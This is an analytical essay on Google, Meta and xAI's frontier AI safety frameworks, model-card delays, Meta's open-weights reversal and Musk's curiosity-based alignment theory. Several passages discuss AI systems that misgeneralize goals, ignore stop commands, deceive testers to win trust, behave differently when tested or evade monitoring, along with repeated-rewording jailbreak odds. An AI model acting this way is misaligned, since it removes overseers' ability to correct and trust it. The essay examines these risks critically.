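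| 2.0, February 2025 | The response may include a pause in release or development | Before general release |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a pause | Before any external release, but not for further development |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a pause | Before external release, but not for internal use or further development |

The change mostly affects development, because Google still can't release a model at a critical level without internal approval. Some later wording is stricter. Version 3.0 extended the approval rule from general releases to external ones, and version 3.1 turned examples of acceptable risk into conditions.

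Other details became harder to check, however. In 2024 Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The current version gives no interval. The threshold for speeding up AI research originally mentioned a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of overall AI progress as an example, and since version 3.0 the wording has been only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

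Google announced version 3.0 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) as its most comprehensive approach yet. The post covered manipulation, misalignment and a more detailed assessment process, but it didn't mention that the pause had been removed, so readers had to compare the versions to find out. Anthropic gave up much more when it rewrote its policy, but it told readers what it was changing and argued for the changes.

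Of the four tests, version 3.1 does best on the trigger, because a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before release. Google also accepts that a release may be late, but only if its own reviewers insist. It doesn't rank safety ahead of capability. Outside checks are also weak. Google will involve outsiders where "required or appropriate", and it only "aims" to tell governments if a model poses an unmitigated danger to public safety.

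### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Model cards are one of the few ways outsiders can see how Google applies its framework. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without publishing anything about its safety tests, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

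Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said that the company had run safety tests but considered the release experimental, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. That explanation would be fair for a small trial, but Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, saying that it wanted to get its most intelligent model to more people as soon as possible.

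The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the six-page card "meager".

A longer report followed in late June. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of a breach of trust and asking it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Google's defence depended on this definition. If an experimental release doesn't count as deployment, a company can let millions of people use a model and still say that the report isn't due.

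Google seems to have run the tests, so the episode suggests a lack of openness more than a lack of caution. OpenAI had made a stronger public commitment to safety, but that same spring it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. The model card is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model was released, and Google published a separate report on how it had applied the framework.

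### The Gemini 4 releases

Google released four Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026, and their safety documents are uneven. It announced the first, Argon, on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), saying the model would roll out soon. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that cybersecurity defenders got access first. Google had not promised to do this, but it is close to what Bostrom recommended in 2002, since defenders could look for weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

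The safety documents came about two weeks later. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, the date on Argon's model card. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Google also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. The company no longer gives a figure for how much acceleration would count, so outsiders can't easily tell how close it is to the threshold.

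| Model | How Google released it | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | To cybersecurity defenders first, from 30 September | Model card on 13 October and a long safety report the same month |
| Carbon | Announced on 28 October with defenders first, then generally available on 10 November | No card in Google's index until at least 5 November |
| Hydrogen | The model below Neon in the range | No card in the index until at least 5 November |
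| Neon | Directly to paying users on 18 November | Not clear whether a card came with the release |

The entries for the later models come from Google DeepMind's own index, *Model cards*. A November version listed only Argon from the Gemini 4 family, and its newest entry was from 5 November. So Carbon had no listed card for at least eight days after its announcement. The index doesn't show whether Google published one by Carbon's general release on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026), or whether Neon's release came with one.

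Google could argue that giving selected defenders access isn't a public release, so Argon's documents and possibly Carbon's weren't late. Its framework also allows it to skip a full assessment for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers if its reviewers accept the risk. But since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so what counts as deployment is also a legal question.

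Carbon should also have had its own documents. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Outsiders can't tell from Argon's results how well the safeguards hold on a stronger model, particularly in cybersecurity, where misuse is a concern.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Neon as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. Google gave defenders no head start this time, according to *Google, Gemini 4 Neon 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. With its security filters off, Neon scored 48.3% on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, against Carbon's 54.8%. Google may have reasoned that defenders already had Carbon, the stronger model. That would be a good reason, but the framework doesn't require a head start, so Google can drop the practice at any time.

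### When Hassabis would support a pause

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause to let society and regulation catch up, if every other company and every country paused too. He said he thought so. He had long hoped that, as AGI came close, researchers would work on the last steps together in something like an AI version of CERN, the international physics laboratory.

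Almost any developer could accept that condition, because no developer would fall behind its competitors if they all paused. A single country or company could also prevent the pause by refusing to join. Anthropic's written commitments to delay don't require every company and country to take part. Hassabis was describing his own view in an interview, and Google's framework doesn't include even this conditional pause.

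His answer shows that he thinks a slower, shared effort would be better than racing to AGI, and that Google DeepMind can't create one alone. Whether this excuses the company from doing more by itself depends on how much one developer's restraint can help.

### Does restraint only work if everyone joins in?

Google DeepMind has called securing advanced models a "collective-action problem", the same defence that Anthropic gave for changing its policy. The argument is strongest for theft and misuse, because a criminal needs only the least protected of several equally capable models. Other companies' spending on better safeguards then barely benefits society, and they may lose customers to the company that spent less.

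But this works only if the models are about equally capable. When Google's model is the best at something dangerous, a criminal can't get the same help elsewhere, so Google's safeguards matter a great deal. A developer that describes its new model as state of the art in cybersecurity can't also assume that a competitor's model already allows the same attacks. Even a lead of a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

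The argument is also much weaker for accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google and four other companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If Google eliminated its own risk, the total would fall by about a fifth, to about 3.9%, even if no other company changed anything.

Google could still answer, as Anthropic did, that a company that pauses alone lets careless competitors take the lead. This is the best reason to refuse an unconditional pause, but it isn't a reason for Google to judge its safeguards against weaker ones or publish model cards late, since it could produce better documents without losing the lead.

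If Google believes that stronger protection depends on others, it could say what it would do once they agreed, including which companies would have to join, what security level they would all meet, and when they would pause together. Competitors could then accept or refuse the offer, and outsiders could see whether Google did what it had promised.

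## Why did Meta call open release the safer course, and why did it then close its best model?

Meta argued for years that AI would be safer if anyone could download powerful models. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, its best model at the time, but withheld the weights. It has since released the weights of a version of Muse Spark, but not until three days after it began offering developers a stronger model whose weights it withheld. Safety may have played some part in these decisions, but competition and revenue explain them better. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had named the business condition that allowed Meta to afford open release, and that condition then changed.

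### Zuckerberg's case for open weights

Zuckerberg set out the argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published in July 2024 alongside the Llama 3.1 models. By "open source" he meant open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of the term, uses it more strictly. The group wrote in 2023 that Llama 2 wasn't open source because Meta restricted how people could use it, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

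His safety argument rests on four logically independent claims: outsiders can find the flaws in an open model, spreading AI stops anyone from getting too much power, the models give attackers little extra help, and hostile states would steal closed models anyway.

Zuckerberg compared AI with open-source software, which he said had been more secure because anyone can inspect it. The comparison partly holds, since researchers outside the big companies can't look inside closed models and so depend on open ones. But a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, and finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Most Linux users want bug fixes, but anyone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old version after its developer strengthens the safeguards.

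Nobody can take back released weights, which is a problem for the other three claims too. Meta's answer is to test harder before release. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety framework, Meta says that before an open release it will assume attackers can retrain the model. It will also train the model on dangerous subjects itself, to estimate how capable somebody else could make it. That is the right kind of test, but if Meta's estimate is too low, it can't correct the mistake by withdrawing the model.

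The claim about power was central to the 2024 letter, and Zuckerberg developed it in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He expects wide access to AI to improve cybersecurity too, because defenders would use it to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers look for.

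The comparison works only where attack and defence are roughly equal. In court, both sides speak before the judge decides, but someone who releases a dangerous virus doesn't wait for the defenders, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even if they have the same AI. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models, and that governments should control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to emerge, but a company can change very little about a release once it has published the weights.

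Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the greater worry is whether people can control the systems at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quoted a similar complaint from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

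Zuckerberg does discuss control in the essay. He thinks many AI agents with different owners would keep each other in check. He also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they can trust them, so mass adoption would show that the alignment problem had been solved. This second argument is weak because people often trust products with hidden faults, and an agent that concealed its bad goals well would be easy to trust.

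On misuse, the 2024 letter says a model should be compared with what an attacker could quickly find through a search engine. A model that can work out why a novice's experiment failed would help an attacker much more than a search engine does, unlike one that only repeats a textbook. Zuckerberg also accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create new harms. Llama 3.1 may have added little to what a search engine offers, but Meta has to show this again for every new model.

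Finally, Zuckerberg argued that closing models wouldn't keep them from China, because hostile states are good at espionage, the weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies couldn't stop a determined thief. But theft is risky and gets the model to one state, while open release gives it to every state and criminal group on the same day. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta answered that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. That is probably true, but it is a better argument for releasing old models than for releasing the best ones.

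The 2026 essay also makes this claim harder to defend. In it, Zuckerberg wrote that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" and that export controls on chips should continue. If rival states could steal every leading model soon after it was finished, a two-month advantage wouldn't be worth much.

### The business reasons

Zuckerberg acknowledged that open release also served Meta's interests. He didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's closed AI as it had depended on Apple's phones, and Entrepreneur reported that he called Apple's restrictions a major reason for his support of open source. He also wrote in the 2024 letter that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Meta therefore gave up less revenue by giving Llama away than OpenAI or Anthropic would have by giving away their models.

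Zuckerberg never promised to release every model openly. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it openly seemed irresponsible. Meta's later decision to keep Muse Spark closed therefore changed its practice but didn't break a commitment.

### What Meta's framework required

In February 2025 Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, works out how someone could use a model to cause each one, and then tests models for the abilities this would require. One scenario is an AI breaking into a fully updated, well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. Being good at coding wouldn't be enough for a model to meet that description, but it would lead Meta to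 run more tests.

The company sorts its models into three levels. It revised the rules in April 2026.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk enough: stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk enough: continue only if catastrophic risk is acceptable |
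| High | The model gives significant help with a scenario but doesn't enable it: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only with proven safeguards |
| Moderate (since 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant help: release | The model couldn't substantially contribute: release |

The 2025 version required Meta to stop, so Meta was stricter on paper than Google, which had a much better reputation for caution but weakened its own pause commitment that same month.

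Meta's rule allowed a possible exception, though. Meta would first try to reduce the risk to the moderate level, then look for other barriers between the threat scenario and an actual catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and reassess the model. Otherwise, it would stop developing the model until it had adequate safeguards. This process is reasonable, since each scenario describes only part of the path to a catastrophe, but it let Meta revise its rules just when they were holding up a model. Meta also had no numerical definition of significant help and left the final judgement to its senior staff.

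The threshold was also very high. A catastrophe counted only if nobody could already cause it with existing tools. If a competitor had released an equally dangerous model, Meta could have argued that its own added no new risk.

Meta described the 2026 revision as strengthening its standards, and in several ways it did. The company now compares each danger with a world without general-purpose AI, which makes it much harder to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. It added loss of control as a third risk category, covering models that cheat on safety tests or evade monitoring. It made the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for the decisions, and promised a report with every frontier release. These changes may have contributed to Meta's rise in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

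Some of the tests now also have numerical thresholds. If a model can solve at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk until it has completed harder tests. For biological weapons, Meta's example standard is at least 80% safe responses on one test, and at least 40% when people try to get around the safeguards. The 40% threshold is worryingly low, but because Meta published it, outsiders can argue for a higher one.

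Meta changed its instruction at the critical level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The new text is softer in tone, and "acceptable" risk is vaguer than a stop, but it is probably no weaker overall. Meta also says in the framework that it will continue developing a model at that level only once it has proven safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta must therefore still halt development until it has those safeguards, and the halt can now begin at a lower level of danger.

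Meta's trigger for halting a project is fairly good, and the company accepts the losses a halt would bring. But it puts safety first only for its most dangerous models, and the outside check is weak because Meta's own executives assign the risk levels. In August 2026 Zuckerberg added that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so a director who blocked a release would depend on him for re-election.

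### Refusing the European code

In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company wouldn't sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

The refusal didn't exempt Meta from the Act, and open release wouldn't have either. Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Act excuses open-source models from some duties, but not if they carry systemic risk, the category that covers frontier models.

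Nine months later Meta wrote measurable thresholds, one of the code's provisions, into its own framework, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. Kaplan may therefore have objected less to the safety measures than to who gets to interpret them.

### How the best model became closed

Twelve days after Kaplan's announcement, Zuckerberg published Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about giving everyone a powerful AI of their own. He warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that Meta might open less. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg said that Meta had never opened everything. He also gave a commercial reason for holding some models back, saying they had become too large for most people to use,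 so sharing them might mainly help competitors.

A new Meta division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama* described it as a pivot away from open weights. Meta offered selected developers a preview through an API, which lets their software use a model running on Meta's computers. Many developers who had built on Llama were unhappy.

Meta started releasing open models again in August with Muse Glimmer, a family small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

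| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, Meta's best at the time | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a family of small models | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's best at the time | Undecided at release |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's best at the time | Offered through the API |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with limits on commercial use |

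Meta kept the August promise about nine weeks later, when its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Mac desktops. The company said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. But on the day downloads began, Meta had published only a model card and said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". A late report matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because Meta can't withdraw an open model if outside readers find a serious problem.

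Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two versions of a new model as the company's most capable. Meta seems to have kept their weights closed since. So by December it had opened a later version of the model it closed in April, but apparently not its best model.

### Safety, competition or revenue?

The safety explanation has some support. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he would hold back a model that was too dangerous to open, and he repeated the warning in 2025. Meta also acknowledges in its framework that attackers can retrain open weights. A model can be too dangerous to release openly but safe enough to offer through an API, where Meta can monitor and block users.

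But Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that open releases would resume "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which sounds more like an organisational reason. He didn't say that Meta had solved a safety problem. Safety would be a more convincing explanation if Meta published test results showing that Muse Wonder was safe to sell but too dangerous to release openly.

Competitive motives fit the order of releases better. Zuckerberg wrote that the industry copies innovations within months and that people always want the most advanced model. A company that believes this would keep its newest model closed and open an older one once it had a better one. Opening the older model can also help the company compete. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, calling Muse Spark Open the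 most capable open-weight model from the US. Chinese developers have led in open models, and Zuckerberg wants American ones to replace them.

Revenue explains the timing of the change. Meta didn't sell access to its models in 2024, but by April 2026 it was preparing to. *Life After Llama* described it as positioning itself to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. Once a company charges for its best model, publishing the weights lets other firms sell the same model more cheaply. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, also described Meta's AI bet of more than $100 billion and a warning from its finance chief that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

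Competition and revenue explain both the closing and the partial reopening, whereas safety mostly explains the closing. This doesn't prove what Meta's executives were thinking, and they could have had all three motives.

### Did the argument predict what Meta would do?

If AI is dangerous mainly when a few people control it, the case for opening a model gets stronger as the model gets more powerful. Zuckerberg's argument therefore implied that Meta would open its best models above all. Meta did open Llama 3.1, but it kept the first Muse Spark closed and has so far kept Muse Wonder closed too. His remark about not selling access was a better guide to what Meta would do, because Meta closed its best model as it began to build a business on selling access.

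Zuckerberg could answer that Meta still spreads power by offering its AI to billions of people, free or cheaply. In the 2026 essay he says the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". A model that anyone can use through an app doesn't fit that description. But OpenAI and Google also offer free access to closed models, so on this defence Meta would differ little from the companies it criticises. Users of a closed model also depend on the company's permission, and outsiders can't study the model's weights.

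Meta's current arrangement could become a good safety policy. Meta could release each model through its API first, watch for misuse while defenders prepare, and open the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. Meta would need to say how long it would wait and what evidence would make it keep a model closed. In August, Zuckerberg committed Meta only to "releasing some open source models soon".

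## Is xAI's goal of truth-seeking AI a safety strategy?

Musk thinks a superintelligent AI would be safest if it wanted to understand the universe, because it would find people interesting and preserve them. This theory is about what an AI would want, and it includes no criteria for when xAI should slow down. It also has serious gaps, some of which Musk concedes. In practice, xAI relies on a safety framework much like other companies', and in June 2026 it removed the framework's only two numerical limits.

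### Musk's argument

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He wanted to "create a third option" alongside OpenAI and Google, as *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) recalled. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, reported his view that spectators don't get to decide the outcome. He also said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His reasoning needs roughly these premises:

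1. Somebody will build superintelligent AI, because a pause isn't realistic.
2. A developer can give that AI the overriding goal of understanding the universe.
3. An AI with that goal will be curious about everything, including people.
4. People are more interesting than anything the AI could put in their place.
5. The AI will preserve whatever interests it most, and treat it well.

It would follow that a superintelligence with this goal will preserve humanity, and that a responsible developer should try to build one first.

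Musk said that humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. His comparison left out the things a superintelligence could make. Many of those could be more interesting than an asteroid, and people would have to compete with them too. Musk also said little about why the AI would treat people well.

He preferred curiosity to programmed morality for two reasons. Programming morality raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil double of a Nintendo character, in which training an AI to be good also teaches it what the opposite is, so a small disturbance could flip it to that opposite.

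If Musk's argument is right, xAI never has to choose between capability and safety, because an AI that understands more physics is both more capable and closer to the goal that Musk expects to make it safe. This may be why Musk, who has warned about AI for years, never promised to hold capability back until safety caught up.

### Scott Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan and shared Musk's discomfort with programming one group's morality into an AI. But he thought that xAI couldn't make a maximally curious AI and that people wouldn't be safe if it did.

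Alexander's simplest objection is that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their research usually harms the flies. Curiosity gives a scientist a reason to keep some flies alive, but no reason to be kind to them. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn what it wanted to know and move on. He pointed out that researchers have built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

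A curious AI might not need people. It could scan everyone, run simulations and use the Earth's atoms for something else. It could also find invented creatures more interesting than people. If it judged interest by a mathematical measure of complexity, it might prefer random noise, which is more complex than people by some definitions.

Alexander's other main objection is that training might not give an AI the goal its developers intend. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some actions and penalising others, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions. Suppose xAI rewards an AI for exploring jungles and sending probes to distant moons. The AI might learn to love discovery, or it might learn to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be much easier to achieve if there were nothing in it. The AI would behave the same way with either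 goal until it became powerful enough to empty the solar system.

Alexander acknowledged that every AI developer has this problem, but he thought Musk's plan made it worse. A developer can tell an obedient AI to stop if things go wrong, whereas an AI that cares only about its own curiosity has no reason to listen. Companies can also learn from obedient AIs' mistakes while the AIs are still weak, because customers want them for ordinary work.

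He found little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against praising Nazis, and it hadn't become pro-Nazi. If the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because a curious AI could flip into one that preferred rocks to people because rocks are duller.

In practice, xAI has trained Grok more as Alexander recommended. The company wrote in its August 2025 framework that it trains its models to obey an "instruction hierarchy", which sets whose instructions take priority. That makes Grok an instruction-following assistant like its competitors, regardless of the goals Musk hopes its successors will have.

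### How Musk answered in 2026

Musk gave his fullest defence in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised several similar objections. Patel said that people try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. This is a fairly weak reassurance, since people have also destroyed much of the chimpanzees' habitat. Musk's argument also leaves out care for chimpanzees, which is the main reason conservationists protect them.

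Musk expected robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy, and Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find them more interesting than people. Musk's better answer was that wiping out humanity would free up only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, while the AI would lose everything it could learn from watching humanity develop. If keeping people alive takes almost no resources, even a slight interest in them might be enough for an AI to do so.

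But an AI could have reasons to remove people besides the resources they use, such as the risk that they might try to switch it off. Musk also assumed that the extra robots would be identical. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked why an AI that valued variety wouldn't make the robots different from one another. Even if the argument about resources works, it shows only that people might survive, perhaps in conditions they would hate.

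Patel also questioned whether seeking the truth makes anyone good. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so an AI could be honest about physics and still have terrible aims. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system do their physics within it. That may excuse some of the physicists, but it supports Patel's point, because their honesty about physics didn't stop them from serving those governments.

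When Patel brought up AIs that cheat, Musk argued that "reality is the best verifier". A badly designed rocket blows up, however persuasive its designer is. Testing designs against reality works well for rockets, and is how SpaceX learned to build them, but it works less well for checking an AI's intentions. As Patel pointed out, an AI could design an engine that runs perfectly while hiding from its operators what else it was doing. Musk then suggested building better tools to trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their source, and praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools could help, but they would help just as much with an AI that had a goal other than truth-seeking.

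Musk also argued that forcing an AI to say things it doesn't believe could "make it go insane". He cited HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep it secret from them, and concludes that it should deliver them dead. Mowshowitz read the story as a warning about an AI that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. On that reading, making the AI more truthful wouldn't solve the problem.

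Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also said it would be foolish to assume that people could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he told staff at the newly acquired coding company Cursor that uncontrollable AI was inevitable, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first.

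Landymore thought this made no sense, because it shouldn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. A more charitable reading is that if people will eventually lose control, the AI's initial values matter enormously, and so does who chooses them. But that makes Alexander's training objection much more serious, because xAI couldn't correct those values later if it got them wrong. Musk treated this as a reason to hurry, when it would be a reason to wait for better methods.

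### Four versions of xAI's framework

xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework in February 2025. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limits on Grok at the time. The company listed possible tests with example thresholds, writing each as "X%" followed by a suggested figure, and promised an updated version within three months. The update took about six.

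| Version | Numerical limits | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 draft | Examples only | Covers future models |
| August 2025 | Two | Covers current models |
| December 2025 | The same two | Adds California's definition of catastrophic risk |
| June 2026 | None | Follows the EU's Code of Practice and adds manipulation as a risk |

xAI weakened some of the language between its February draft and its August 2025 framework. In February it wrote that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement, and that it would shut down a system that was making one much more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. It also dropped a sentence saying that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's test results stay within the thresholds.

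The August framework added useful detail. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on restricted supplies, and said it used filters to block help with each. It also set its first two real conditions for releasing a model: the model had to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK.

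### Why critics dismissed the two limits

MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks again with instructions that push it towards a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model answers yes after answering no to the neutral question, the test counts the second answer as a lie.

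xAI used this to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and critics had several complaints. A limit of 1 in 2 is very generous, especially for a company that considers truth-seeking essential to safety. It also sounds stricter than it is, because a model that dodges a question hasn't lied. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of the tests and was honest in only 14%, dodging the rest. A model could therefore meet the limit while giving honest answers much less than half the time.

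A bigger problem is that MASK measures lying on instruction, whereas the danger in losing control is an AI that deceives people for its own reasons. Such an AI might do well on an honesty test to win its developer's trust. xAI admitted in the same framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The limit on restricted questions was more relevant, but an average is a poor measure of what somebody who keeps trying can get. If each new wording of a forbidden question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer after 20 attempts would be about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, which can make things worse, because a person who finds a trick that works can reuse it. xAI didn't say whether the limit applied to attempts that used such tricks. Its set of questions was internal, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

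About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, even though the MASK dishonesty rate it reported for the model, 71.9%, exceeded the framework's generous limit. It was the first new model to do so. xAI argued that the risk was low because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and people would use it mainly for programming. The company could also have cited a passage in the framework that allows releases whose benefits outweigh the risk on a particular test.

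### What replaced them

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It kept both limits and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The earlier versions had focused on more than 100 deaths. The company also said it would review risks such as a model evading oversight before using it widely in-house. Under SB 53, the two limits now potentially had legal force.

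SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, and in May the AI business became a division called SpaceXAI, according to Wikipedia's *SpaceXAI*. The next revision of the framework, dated 30 June 2026, still uses the old name.

In it, xAI says it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it finds the risks acceptable. That wording is firmer than "may" and covers development as well as release. xAI also describes a fuller process in which it gathers evidence on each risk, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, estimates its likelihood and severity, and keeps monitoring after release.

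But xAI has dropped both numerical limits and now makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". There is a reasonable case for this, since a bad number can create false confidence and the MASK limit was a bad number, but xAI could have replaced it with a better one. The EU Code calls for measurable risk tiers, which xAI says it reviews when deciding but doesn't define in the framework. Outsiders could see that 71.9% was above the old 50% limit, but with no stated threshold they can't tell when a risk stops being acceptable.

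The new framework does fairly well on two of the four tests, ranking and cost, because xAI says it will stop if the risk is too high. It does poorly on outside checks and on the trigger, which depends on xAI's own judgement.

The framework also fits badly with what Musk says. xAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and promises to keep that risk acceptable. Less than two months later, Musk told Cursor's staff that loss of control was inevitable. xAI could reconcile the two by saying that the framework covers today's models and Musk was talking about much later ones. It would then need to say at what point it would stop building more capable models, or admit that it doesn't plan to.

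### What Grok did

Grok's conduct is a test of whether xAI puts truth first even in ordinary matters. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that the company had removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk wasn't involved. He also said the system was working as it should, because xAI lets anyone read Grok's instructions. That openness deserves credit because it let people find the problem, but someone at xAI had still been able to tell an AI meant to seek truth to ignore criticism of the company's owner.

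In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". X took the chatbot offline and changed its instructions. The same week, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. xAI published a model card on 20 August, about six weeks after the release, a delay nearly twice as long as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

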